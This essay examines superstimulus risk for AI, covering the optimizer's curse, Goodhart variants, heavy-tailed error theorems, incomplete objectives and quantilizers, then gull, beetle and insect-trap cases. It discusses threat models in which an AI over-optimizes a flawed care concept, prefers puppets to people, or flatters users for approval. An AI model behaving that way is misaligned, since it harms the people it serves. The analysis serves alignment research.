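# Superstimulus risk: responding to what one cares about versus optimizing for it

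## Reacting to a strong stimulus and searching for the strongest one

A superstimulus (biologists also say supernormal stimulus) is an input that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for. The term comes from the study of animal behaviour in the mid-twentieth century, when Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks peck more at a red stick with white bands than at a lifelike model of a parent's head. People have since applied the term to junk food, pornography and video games, and then to artificial intelligence, where the response comes from training instead of evolution.

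The usual human example is the candy bar. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that it contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could have eaten. Their taste was a useful guide to food because sweet and fatty things, in the concentrations they encountered, were usually worth eating. The candy bar is so far outside that range that it appeals to their taste more than any fruit does, even though taste no longer indicates nourishment at those concentrations.

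A superstimulus is not necessarily harmful. A garden strawberry may well be sweeter than a wild one and harm nobody. A superstimulus does harm when following the response to it leads to a worse result than the natural object would have. Candy can easily be both a superstimulus and harmful, because people cannot taste healthfulness and producers therefore gain little by supplying it.

### Responder, producer, searcher

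Discussions of junk food often fail to distinguish three roles. The responder is the one who reacts, here the person eating. The producer makes the thing that causes the reaction. The searcher compares many candidates and keeps the one that gets the strongest reaction, as a food company does when it tests recipes on tasters.

Responding to a strong stimulus, producing it and searching for the strongest one are separate roles. Male beetles in Australia try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which nobody designed to attract beetles, so there is a responder and a producer but no searcher. In Tinbergen's experiments, the chicks only pecked at the models, which the experimenters built and compared. In the consumer economy, companies search and customers mostly respond. Yudkowsky describes the companies' incentive as making one's product five percent more tempting than the leading competitor's.

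One agent can also fill all three roles. A home cook who bakes twenty versions of a brownie and keeps the favourite recipe is producer, searcher and responder at once. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes human history as a large-scale case, in which a species with a taste for sugar grew clever enough to invent new foods, and the tastiest things it can now make are bad for it. The piece is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. Its account fits humanity as a whole better than it fits an individual shopper, who had no hand in the recipe. The difference matters for AI because a system that makes and executes its own plans would resemble the cook more than the shopper.

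Passive responsiveness means reacting to whatever inputs arrive, without looking for ones that would trigger a stronger reaction. Active optimization means searching many possible inputs, plans or products for the one that scores highest. In practice they differ by degree, since even a shopper chooses among the products on a shelf. Selection pressure is how hard a search selects, and its simplest measure is the number of options the searcher compares before taking the best. A diner with a menu applies a little selection pressure, while a planner that can imagine billions of ways to arrange matter applies a great deal.

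### Caring by cue and caring by concept

The candy bar triggers a response to taste. An AI that cares about people would have something more like an attitude towards a kind of thing in the world, and how that could go wrong takes a little longer to explain.

The care target is what an agent's care is supposed to be about, such as living humans. The care concept is the agent's internal representation of that target, and it determines what counts as an instance. An agent can access the target only through some representation of it, so the two can differ without the agent noticing. A substitute is something other than the target that satisfies the care concept more easily or more intensely than the target does. Yudkowsky takes an example from Simon Funk's online novel *After Life*, in which humanity dies out because artificial children are cuter, sweeter and more fun to raise than real ones.

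Some care hardly involves a concept at all. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, and ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced. As far as anyone can tell, squirrels bury nuts without any idea of winter. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use both examples, contrast the real squirrel with an imaginary one that stores nuts as part of a plan to survive until the mating season. The imaginary squirrel would need to understand cold, scarcity, eating and reproduction, and how they connect. Its ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them were capable of understanding this.

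Their account of taste follows the same reasoning. To make early humans want nutrition as such, natural selection would have needed genes that built a concept of health, genes that supplied knowledge of which flavours go with healthy food, and genes that connected this knowledge to appetite. Growing taste buds and wiring them to an existing reward system was far easier. This shortcut worked because, in the environment where it evolved, flavour correlated with nutrition and nutrition with reproductive success. Either correlation could fail once people could refine sugar.

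In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner gives a related argument for why the simple route was so much easier. Genes can attach a reaction to raw sensory signals because those signals arrive at predictable places in the nervous system. For example, a detector for cute faces could feasibly be connected to the cells that carry signals out of the retina. A detector for the thought of one's family is much harder to specify, because the brain learns that concept during life and no gene can determine in advance which neurons will carry it. People blind from birth develop markedly different functional areas in the brain, so a circuit that checked a fixed location for the concept of a person would check the wrong place. Turner's last published estimate was about a 3 percent chance that the genome directly reaches several such mental events.

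Evolved creatures can come to care about more than cues. A commenter on Turner's post proposed that a crude innate detector can pick out roughly the right object during a critical period, and that a learned concept then forms around that object and replaces the detector. Imprinting in young birds seems to work this way, and it fails, as the proposal predicts, when the wrong object is present during that period. Something similar must happen in people, since they come to care about their actual relatives and not just about round faces with large eyes.

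A learned concept is richer than a simple detector, meaning that it draws on more features, relations and background facts. A cute-face detector uses a handful of proportions. A father's concept of his daughter includes her voice, what she did yesterday, her growth from a baby he remembers, and the belief that she goes on having experiences when he is out of the room. A good doll can set off the detector, and may even make him smile for a second or two, but he would not mistake it for his daughter.

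### Why this looks hopeful for AI

If superstimuli work by exploiting thin cues, an agent that cares through a thick concept ought to be much harder to fool, and AI systems seem likely to have thick concepts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI training with evolution in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which is largely a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Natural selection could not point human motives at inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, counting copies carried by relatives), because until recently no human had the concept. Language models, however, begin by learning to predict an enormous body of human writing. They must learn what people mean by "honest", "harmless" and "human" very early, before the later stages of training shape how they behave, so those stages can attach motives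 to concepts the models already have.

Carlsmith claims only that having the concept early makes the motives more likely to attach to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think training usually produces the wrong motive. They argue that the training data fits "do what is really helpful" and "do what makes the user press thumbs-up" equally well, and they take the flattery of recent chatbots as a sign that the systems learned the second. This is a serious objection, and if an AI cares about approval instead of humans, the quality of its concept of a human would never start to matter. The question about superstimuli arises in the more favourable case where the AI does care about humans to some degree, through a learned concept that is roughly right.

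The taste-bud story gives less guidance about that stage than it seems to. Somebody who eats a candy bar because they like sweet things is not mistaken about sweetness. What they like doesn't match what is nutritious, but nutrition was never their own aim; it only made the liking useful to their ancestors. The story therefore shows how a selection process can install a proxy, but not what happens when an agent has the right sort of aim and an imperfect idea of what falls under it.

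A closer human parallel is the person who wants to be healthy and eats the candy bar anyway. The concept of health conflicts with the cue of taste, and the concept sometimes wins. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that knowledge of nutrition changes what people eat, even against their cravings. An AI whose care depended only on a concept would have no craving to overcome. That supports the hopeful case, as long as nobody is searching for things that fool the concept itself.

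### The thesis and the two questions

The strongest version of the thesis is that the danger comes from the search. A care concept with small flaws does little harm when the world supplies its inputs, because ordinary inputs seldom trigger the flaws. But a search for the input that activates the concept most strongly is most likely to end on one that does trigger them.

Suppose a concept mistakes one input in a million for a genuine instance, and every such fake scores higher than any genuine instance. An agent that reacts to a hundred inputs as they arrive has about one chance in ten thousand of meeting a fake. An agent that scores ten million inputs and takes the best will find about ten fakes among them and almost certainly choose one. The concept is equally accurate in both cases. The example depends heavily on the assumption that fakes outscore genuine instances, which is far from obvious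 and may well be false for some concepts.

An audience member raised nearly this thesis after a talk Carlsmith gave in December 2025. Carlsmith had compared AI motives to image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can construct adversarial inputs, which score highly because of a flaw in the evaluator, such as a doctored picture of a gorilla that the program labels a school bus. Classifiers still do decently on most new pictures. The audience member replied that they do so because they involve learning and no search, and that a more capable AI might search a great deal. Two people who agree about everyday life, the questioner added, could likewise disagree badly once each looked very hard for the best possible thing to do.

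Carlsmith largely agreed. A classifier may recognize cats reliably, yet the picture it scores as the most cat-like of all possible pictures may be something strange. Carlsmith also noted as counterevidence that ChatGPT, when asked for the maximally cat picture, simply draws a cat. But that request draws on what the model has learned about cats, while searching through pixels for the highest internal score selects for the model's errors.

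The first question is whether search is the source of the danger. Those who only respond to a stimulus might be seriously harmed even when nothing is searching for the strongest one, as seems to happen with the beetles. A hard search for a cat might also often end at a good example of one.

The other question is whether a rich concept protects an agent that does the searching itself. Fewer fakes should satisfy a rich concept. But the agent has an advantage over a candy company in finding the ones that do, because it can check every candidate directly against its own concept, while the company has to infer customers' tastes from sales. It is not clear, though, that the agent would want to find such fakes, just as a father who loves his daughter does not look for a doll that would fool him.

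The risk depends largely on whether an agent uses a concept to filter actions or as a target to optimize for. Carlsmith imagines someone who is "shmonest", with an idea of honesty slightly different from the ordinary one, who refuses to do whatever counts as dishonest by that idea. This person would reject a slightly different set of actions from everyone else, which seems tolerable. The concept is only filtering actions that come up for other reasons. Someone who tried to give the most honest response possible would be using the concept as a target, and Carlsmith is wary of pushing any concept that far. Search can also defeat a filter, since an agent with ambitious goals may look for a plan that gets past it.

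In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for argument's sake that an AI cares slightly about people and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They still doubt that actual people would come out well. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a good outcome for people would require the AI to enjoy having humans around more than any of the puppets it could build out of the same atoms.

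The evidence on the two questions is uneven. Mathematics can show how far the highest score overstates the real value as the number of options grows, but only given an assumption about the errors that has to come from elsewhere. Animals and consumer markets provide cases with and without a searcher, but rarely controlled comparisons. Experiments offer more control. A researcher can search for the image that a neuron or an artificial network responds to most, check whether it resembles the natural object, and repeat the search on larger models to see whether richness helps. Most of that work concerns recognition, which is different from care. Experiments that optimize inputs for a language model's preferences come closer, because the model chooses between things rather than only labeling them. On whether a capable agent would turn its search against its own concept, the evidence is mostly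 argument about how such agents would be designed.

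## The mathematics of selecting the highest score

When someone scores many options and picks the one with the highest score, its actual value will on average be lower than its score, even if each score is an unbiased estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing about decision analysts who recommend the alternative with the highest estimated value.

Suppose three projects are each worth exactly 0, and the error in each estimate of their value follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With thirty projects, the expected shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

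The curse arises whether or not the errors follow a bell curve. Let B be the project with the highest true value. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as B's estimate, since otherwise B would have been chosen. B's estimate equals B's true value on average, and no project has a higher true value than B. So the chosen project's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors ever change which project is chosen.

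Real differences between the projects reduce the effect but don't remove it. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best project has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, and the highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.07. The 0.54 figure comes from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.

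Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which lowers high estimates by combining each one with prior beliefs about such projects. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar Bayesian analysis that its author co-wrote, published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

The adjustment removes the disappointment more reliably than it improves the choice. If true values and errors have the same variance, the right correction is to halve each estimate's distance from the average, which leaves the same project ranked first. The choice changes only when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, suppose true values have a variance of 1 around 0. An estimate of 3 whose error also has a variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6 and becomes the better choice. An agent that corrected its care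 concept this way would prefer familiar instances to strange ones with slightly higher scores, provided it knew the concept was less reliable on strange ones.

### Noise and unfamiliar territory

The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, can arise just from selecting for a high measure. The other two involve interfering with the causes of the measure, or other agents with their own goals.

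Regressional Goodhart is a more general form of the optimizer's curse. If the measure is the goal plus noise, selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get players who are better than average but not as good as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four variants because it affects every inexact measure.

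Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The candy bar is one example. The relationship can fail because the measure was always a simplification, just as a straight line may fit a curve well over the observed range but badly beyond it. It can also fail because the world or the measuring instrument behaves differently at the extreme. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

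*Embedded Agency* compares the two kinds to interpolation and extrapolation. An agent can estimate and correct for noise within the familiar range, but a sharp change outside that range is harder to anticipate because the agent's experience may contain no sign of it.

### A search that overestimates and still helps

Let each option have a true value V and an error X, and let its score be V + X. V and X are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

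An agent that takes the only option it meets gets an average true value of 0 and an average error of 0. If it instead compares n options and takes the one with the highest score, the winning score averages √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, because the score has a variance of 2. That maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million, so the winning scores average about 2.18, 4.58 and 6.88. The true value V and the error X have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of the winning score on average. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.09, 2.29 and 3.44, and the score overestimates it by the same amount on average.

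The agent that searches a million options misjudges the value of its choice by more than the agent that searches ten, but it also makes a better choice. If it could see true values directly, it would get 4.86 instead of 3.44, and this gap widens as the search grows. Even so, more search never makes the outcome worse in this model.

Larger normal errors make search less useful but never harmful. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, the highest-scoring of a million candidates has an average true value of only about 1.54, which is still more than the 1.03 for the highest-scoring of a thousand.

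Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal case to errors that are correlated with the true value. They model optimization by looking only at options whose score exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. Write a for the variance of the true value, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. For large m, the average true value of the remaining options is approximately

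m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

which grows without limit as long as a is greater than b. They call the result benign Goodhart, because the correlation between score and true value among the top options goes to zero while the true value keeps rising. In other words, the score becomes useless for ranking the finalists, but all the finalists are excellent.

The true value falls with m only if a + c, the covariance between score and true value across all options, is negative. Such a score is misleading even before the agent searches hard. So if all the variables are normally distributed, an agent whose care concept works on ordinary cases risks little by searching hard with it.

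### Heavier tails

Extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution. An error beyond 10 standard deviations is nearly forty quadrillion times less likely than one beyond 5. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the threshold rises.

The same search can be run with errors that follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Far out in the tails, doubling a threshold makes an error beyond it only about eight times less likely. These errors have a variance of 3, so the fair comparison is with normal errors of the same variance. The table gives the average true value of the highest-scoring option.

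| Options compared | Normal errors, variance 1 | Normal errors, variance 3 | Heavy-tailed errors, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 2.43 | 0.03 |

When the errors have heavy tails, the highest-scoring of a million options is worth hardly more than one picked at random. Its score averages about 140, and nearly all of that is error. With ten options, the heavy-tailed score does slightly better than the normal one, because most of its errors are smaller and the huge ones seldom turn up. Someone who tested both scores only on short lists would therefore prefer the heavy-tailed one, even though it fails on long lists.

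Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They showed that the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold t returns to the average of all options as t goes to infinity. Raising t corresponds to comparing more options. The theorem assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. It also requires the error X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that the chance that two independent errors add up to more than some large number approaches twice the chance that a single error exceeds it, so a very large sum is almost always due to one of the two errors. The tail of V must also be light enough that the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by t to some power greater than 1, becomes negligible compared with the chance that X exceeds t.

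The proof compares the errors that different options need to pass a threshold. With a threshold of 100 and the heavy-tailed errors from the table, an option with a true value of 0 needs an error above 100, and an option with a true value of 1 needs an error above 99. The second error is only about 3 percent more likely than the first, so passing is almost no evidence of which option we have. (With normal errors and a threshold of 10, the better option would be about 15,000 times more likely to pass, which is why selection works there.) Among options with ordinary true values, those that pass therefore have much the same true values as those that fail.

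Almost every option that passes has an ordinary true value and an enormous error, because the other ways of passing are much less likely. A very bad option would need an even larger error, and very bad options are rare to begin with. An option could also pass with a fairly large value and a fairly large error, but that takes two unusual events, and when errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous one is much more likely. An option is even less likely to pass almost entirely because of its true value, since V has a light tail.

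The same paper proves the opposite for errors with sufficiently light tails. If an error's chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with its chance of exceeding t as t grows, and true values have no upper limit, then the average true value above the threshold grows without limit, again assuming independence.

How much harm heavy-tailed errors do depends on how heavy the tail of the true values is. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model both errors and true values with power laws, where the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x. If the true values have the heavier tail, the correlation between score and value among the top options approaches 1, so a very high score usually means a very good option. Hard search could therefore be safer than the table suggests if some outcomes really are enormously better than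 others.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide for the unfavourable case. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These requirements apply only when the errors have thick enough tails. With normal errors, a much less accurate score would be enough.

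### Whether the agent could correct for it

In the example with Student's t errors, expected true value rises with the score up to a little above 3, where it reaches about 1, and then declines. An option that scores 100 has an expected true value of about 0.04. A Bayesian agent that knew its errors had heavy tails would therefore pick an option that scored about 3 over one that scored far higher, however many options it had examined.

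This is a real remedy, but it requires the agent to know how its errors behave at the extreme, where it has the least experience. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of the scores from two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to produce higher-scoring ones. They sampled tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores and found no scores high enough to cause the catastrophic effect. But sampling is weak evidence about events too rare to appear in the sample, and they acknowledge that a stronger search might have found some.

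Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can never locate the breaking point in advance. Knowing the tail of the error would require knowing the true goal well enough to compute it, which would make the measure unnecessary. They regard harmful over-optimization as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between what developers intend and what they measure can grow in so many ways. They call for a limit on how hard anyone optimizes such systems.

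The first half of this argument is persuasive, because the table shows how a test under mild selection can favour the wrong score. The claim about the default is weaker. The theorems behind it cover particular families of distributions, and some of those give mild results. Not knowing which family applies is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the bad ones more likely.

### Errors that favour bad options

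So far the errors have mostly been independent of the true value, which makes good and bad options equally likely to be overrated. This seems unrealistic for a care concept. A convincing puppet of a person has a high score but a low true value because it is a puppet, so its error is large.

Kwa and colleagues show how much this matters with a small example. True values are standard normal. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other options get no error. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero, whatever the true value. Yet when the threshold is high, almost every option that passes has a true value between −1 and 1, because only those options have errors that could lift them that far. The expected true value of the selected option therefore stays below 1, however hard the agent selects. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of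 dependence between error and true value explains why other researchers have measured declines in true quality when they optimized hard against reward models.

Selecting for high scores can also push the true value below average. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the true value is always positive and averages 1, and options with lower true values tend to have larger errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls towards 0, the worst possible value, instead of returning to 1. A lighter tail makes the decline faster in their example, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a case in which selection drives the true value towards minus infinity. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but those of worse options have thicker tails.

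These examples are constructed, and none shows that a learned concept's errors behave this way. They do show that a hard search can be unsafe even when the concept is right on average and its errors are small. For the search to be safe, any large errors must also not be concentrated among the bad options.

Even a return to the average can be a disaster, depending on what is being averaged. A diner whose search has become useless still gets an average meal from the menu. Carlsmith considers an agent that chooses among arrangements of all the matter it can reach. If its slightly wrong values stop tracking the right ones at the extreme, the expected result is about as good as a random arrangement, which contains no people. Carlsmith considers this the nearest thing to a formal argument that small mistakes in values are fatal under extreme optimization, but adds that it still needs an account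 of when and why the correlation breaks down. As it stands, the argument would also apply to most humans, judged by one another's values, since those differ slightly too.

### Features that the concept omits

A concept can also fail without random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective contains only some of them. More of any attribute is better but uses up limited resources. The robot's objective is perfectly accurate about the attributes it includes.

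In this model, if the robot's optimization converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the optimization would not have converged.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement ends up giving those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of about 14.1. As the system moves toward that result, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

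Fourteen out of 20 is not a catastrophe, which would require the omitted attributes to fall far enough below zero to outweigh all gains elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's precise condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

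A richer concept omits fewer features, but the theorem applies even if it omits only one, so richness does not seem to protect an agent that searches. However, the model assumes that the robot can always save resources by cutting an omitted attribute without losing anything it values, which is not obviously true of the features of a living person. A care concept might leave out the liver, but if it includes a long life of walking and talking, the way to satisfy it with the fewest resources may well involve a liver. Leaving a feature out is dangerous if the agent can build something else that supplies the remaining features with fewer resources.

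In the same model, two measures can protect the person. If the robot must keep all omitted attributes where they started, any gain on its objective is a real gain. The person can also revise the objective periodically, adding whatever has become scarce. Combining the two leads to the best possible state in the model, but the robot must hold constant many things that nobody has listed for it and let the person change its objective.

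### Quantilizers

Some designs fall between passive responsiveness and maximization. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one called the quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it addresses the problem of an agent whose objective leaves out something its operators care about. For example, an agent tasked with making money on the stock market might have no reason to avoid causing a crash.

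A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a competent person would take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score and keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability under that distribution. It picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1, the quantilizer in the example imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over every action the person might take, however unlikely.

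Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes each kept action 1/q times as likely as before and every other action impossible. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm times its probability, so if harms are never negative, it can grow by a factor of at most 1/q. This safety guarantee holds even if the designers don't know what the harms are or where the score goes wrong. Taylor also showed, as *When to use quantilization* sets out, that among all agents that never make an action more than 1/q times as likely, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score.

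With q = 0.01, if the trusted person's actions cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer's will do so at most once in ten thousand. The same calculation applies to the earlier example, in which one input in a million was a high-scoring fake and a hard search almost certainly ended on one. The fakes make up a ten-thousandth of the top 1 percent of inputs, and the quantilizer picks at random from that 1 percent, so it chooses a fake only once in ten thousand times.

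In return for this guarantee, the quantilizer gives up some performance when picking the highest score would have been harmless. In the example where values and errors are both standard normal, a random choice from the top 1 percent is worth about 1.88 on average, compared with 3.44 for the best of a million. With the heavy-tailed errors, the quantilizer does much better than the maximizer, averaging about 0.64 compared with 0.03. The quantilizer's averages don't change as the number of options grows, because it always chooses from the top 1 percent.

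The bound gives only limited protection. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a hundred times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause one every time. Even an action that a person would take only once in a billion times might be so harmful that making it a hundred times more likely is unacceptable. The distribution also has to be trustworthy, which is hard to arrange for actions that no person has ever been able to take.

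Repetition weakens the bound further. If an agent quantilizes three decisions separately at q = 0.01, a particular sequence of three actions can become a million times as likely as it was for the person. Each step may look normal even though nobody would have carried out the whole plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but assumes that the costs are independent. Quantilizing once over complete plans avoids the multiplication, but it requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

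The cap applies to successes as well as disasters. If people succeed at a task once in a million attempts, an agent with q = 0.01 that imitates them will succeed at most once in ten thousand. Anyone who wants an AI to do things that people almost never do will be tempted to lower q, but dividing q by ten makes the guarantee ten times weaker.

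## Harm without an optimizer and harm from competing producers

Experimenters have built some superstimuli on purpose, natural selection has produced others, companies sell a great many, and a few are accidents. If search is the main source of danger, the accidental ones should do much less harm than the rest.

### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip. Tinbergen showed young chicks cardboard heads with patches of various colours and counted the pecks. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues point out in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), although people often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later decided that he had spoiled the result by presenting the red-patched head more often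 than the others, and he adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment.

The original data sheets and models stayed in Leiden when Tinbergen left for Oxford, according to Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate. Ten Cate and colleagues made replicas of the models and ran both versions of the experiment. When they showed the model with the red patch more often than the others, the chicks again did not peck at it most. When they showed every model equally often, the chicks pecked at red most. The extra showings had made the chicks lose interest in the red model more than in the others. Tinbergen had guessed correctly, but his guess had been treated as a result for decades before it was tested.

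A real gull's bill has a red patch. The superstimulus was the striped red rod that Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck described in 1950. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) reports tests of such a rod on a related species. The chicks in the main trials had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. The table gives the average number of pecks in thirty seconds.

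| Trial | Chicks | Flat model of a parent's head | Striped red rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 |
| Second | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Third | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 |

The difference in the third trial was small enough to be due to chance, so the rod sometimes doubles the response and sometimes adds almost nothing.

In the second trial, Ross-Smith also gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time. White stripes raised the count from 10.4 to 17.1, although the parents have no such stripes. Doubling the length of the bill, or making it as thin as the rod, made almost no difference. More of a feature is not always better. When Ross-Smith tested seven rods of different thicknesses, pecking increased with thickness up to 3 to 4.5 millimetres and then declined. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, found that a very long, thin bill did no better than the standard model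 with another species of gull.

It is still unclear what chicks take the rod for. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith's model of the underside of the head drew no more pecks than the side view. The idea that the rod resembles food had somewhat better support, since young gulls eat worms and small fish, which may be long, reddish and ringed. Earlier researchers had also noticed that chicks call to model heads but are fairly quiet when they peck at rods. If chicks take the rod for food, it is an exaggerated worm rather than an exaggerated parent, and its success is poor evidence about how chicks recognize parents. The preference could also just be an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

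The experimenters did all the searching, and they compared only dozens of models. That was enough to find an object that looks nothing like a gull, because the chick's response depends on so few features. The chick got no food from the rod, but it lost at most a little energy, and nothing in the nest would replace the rod once the experimenter put it away.

The chicks' preference for the rod is inborn, but learned responses can overshoot in much the same way. Suppose an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one shade of green but not to a slightly yellower one. The animal may then respond most strongly to a third shade, further from yellow than the rewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift, and some researchers regard it as essentially the same as the supernormal response. Learning a response from examples therefore doesn't by itself protect an animal from superstimuli.

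### Traps that nobody designed

In the early 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with short brown beer bottles along roads in Western Australia. They laid four bottles on open ground. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), beetles had landed on two of them within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and all stayed until the biologists removed them. The beetles lost more than a little energy, and another male held on to its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

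The bottles were golden brown like a female and had small bumps near the base like the dimples that cover her body. They had long been dry, so beer was not the attraction. According to *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019), the males also ignored fertile females nearby. The trap ended when the manufacturer changed to a bottle without bumps. KUNC reports that brewers made the change after learning that the bottles affected the beetle population. But Gwynne and Rentz counted only the beetles on bottles, so the size of any decline in the region is unclear.

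Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a rapid change in the environment leads animals to prefer something that lowers their survival or reproduction. Other traps involve polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Water polarizes the light it reflects, and many insects use this to find a place to lay their eggs. Solar panels, asphalt and oil also polarize light, and can attract these insects more than water does. ConservationBytes' *All that glitters is not gold* describes dragonflies drowning as they tried to lay eggs on oil.

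Farmers in the American Midwest used red insulators on their electric fences. Hummingbirds mistook the insulators for flowers and died when they touched the wire.

It is harder to establish how much such accidents reduce whole populations. *Street lighting has detrimental impacts on local insect populations* (Boyes, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compared stretches of hedge or grass that had had street lights for at least five years with matching unlit stretches nearby, at 27 sites in southern England. Lit hedgerows had 47 percent fewer moth caterpillars than unlit ones, and lit grass had 33 percent fewer. These local effects are large, but street lights directly illuminate only about 1.1 percent of the region's land, not counting roads and built-up areas. Boyes and colleagues concluded that direct street lighting has probably contributed little to the national decline in moths.

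Even the local loss may have little to do with superstimuli. White LED lamps attract about as many moths as the older sodium lamps, or slightly fewer, yet Boyes and colleagues found larger losses under LEDs. They suspect that moths lay fewer eggs in lit places. Whether a lamp is a superstimulus also depends on why insects gather at it. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* lists several explanations, including that insects steer by a lamp as if it were the moon and that lamps blind them. A lamp might well be a superstimulus if insects mistake it for the moon, but blinding them involves no such mistake.

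Robertson and Blumstein name two cases in which a trap eliminated a local population. An endangered lizard lost one of its last two populations after people planted trees in its habitat, which gave predators somewhere to perch. The other case is a butterfly, Edith's checkerspot. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes how a large, isolated population came to depend on a foreign plantain that cattle ranching had brought to western North America. When ranching ended in 2005, the butterflies could no longer use the plant and soon died out. Butterflies that fed on a different plant recolonized the site in 2013 and 2014.

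Neither case involves a superstimulus in the strict sense. The lizards already preferred the habitat that the trees made more dangerous, and the plantain was excellent food while it lasted. The two best-documented losses therefore show how a sudden change can harm animals that cannot foresee it, but not how a misleading signal can.

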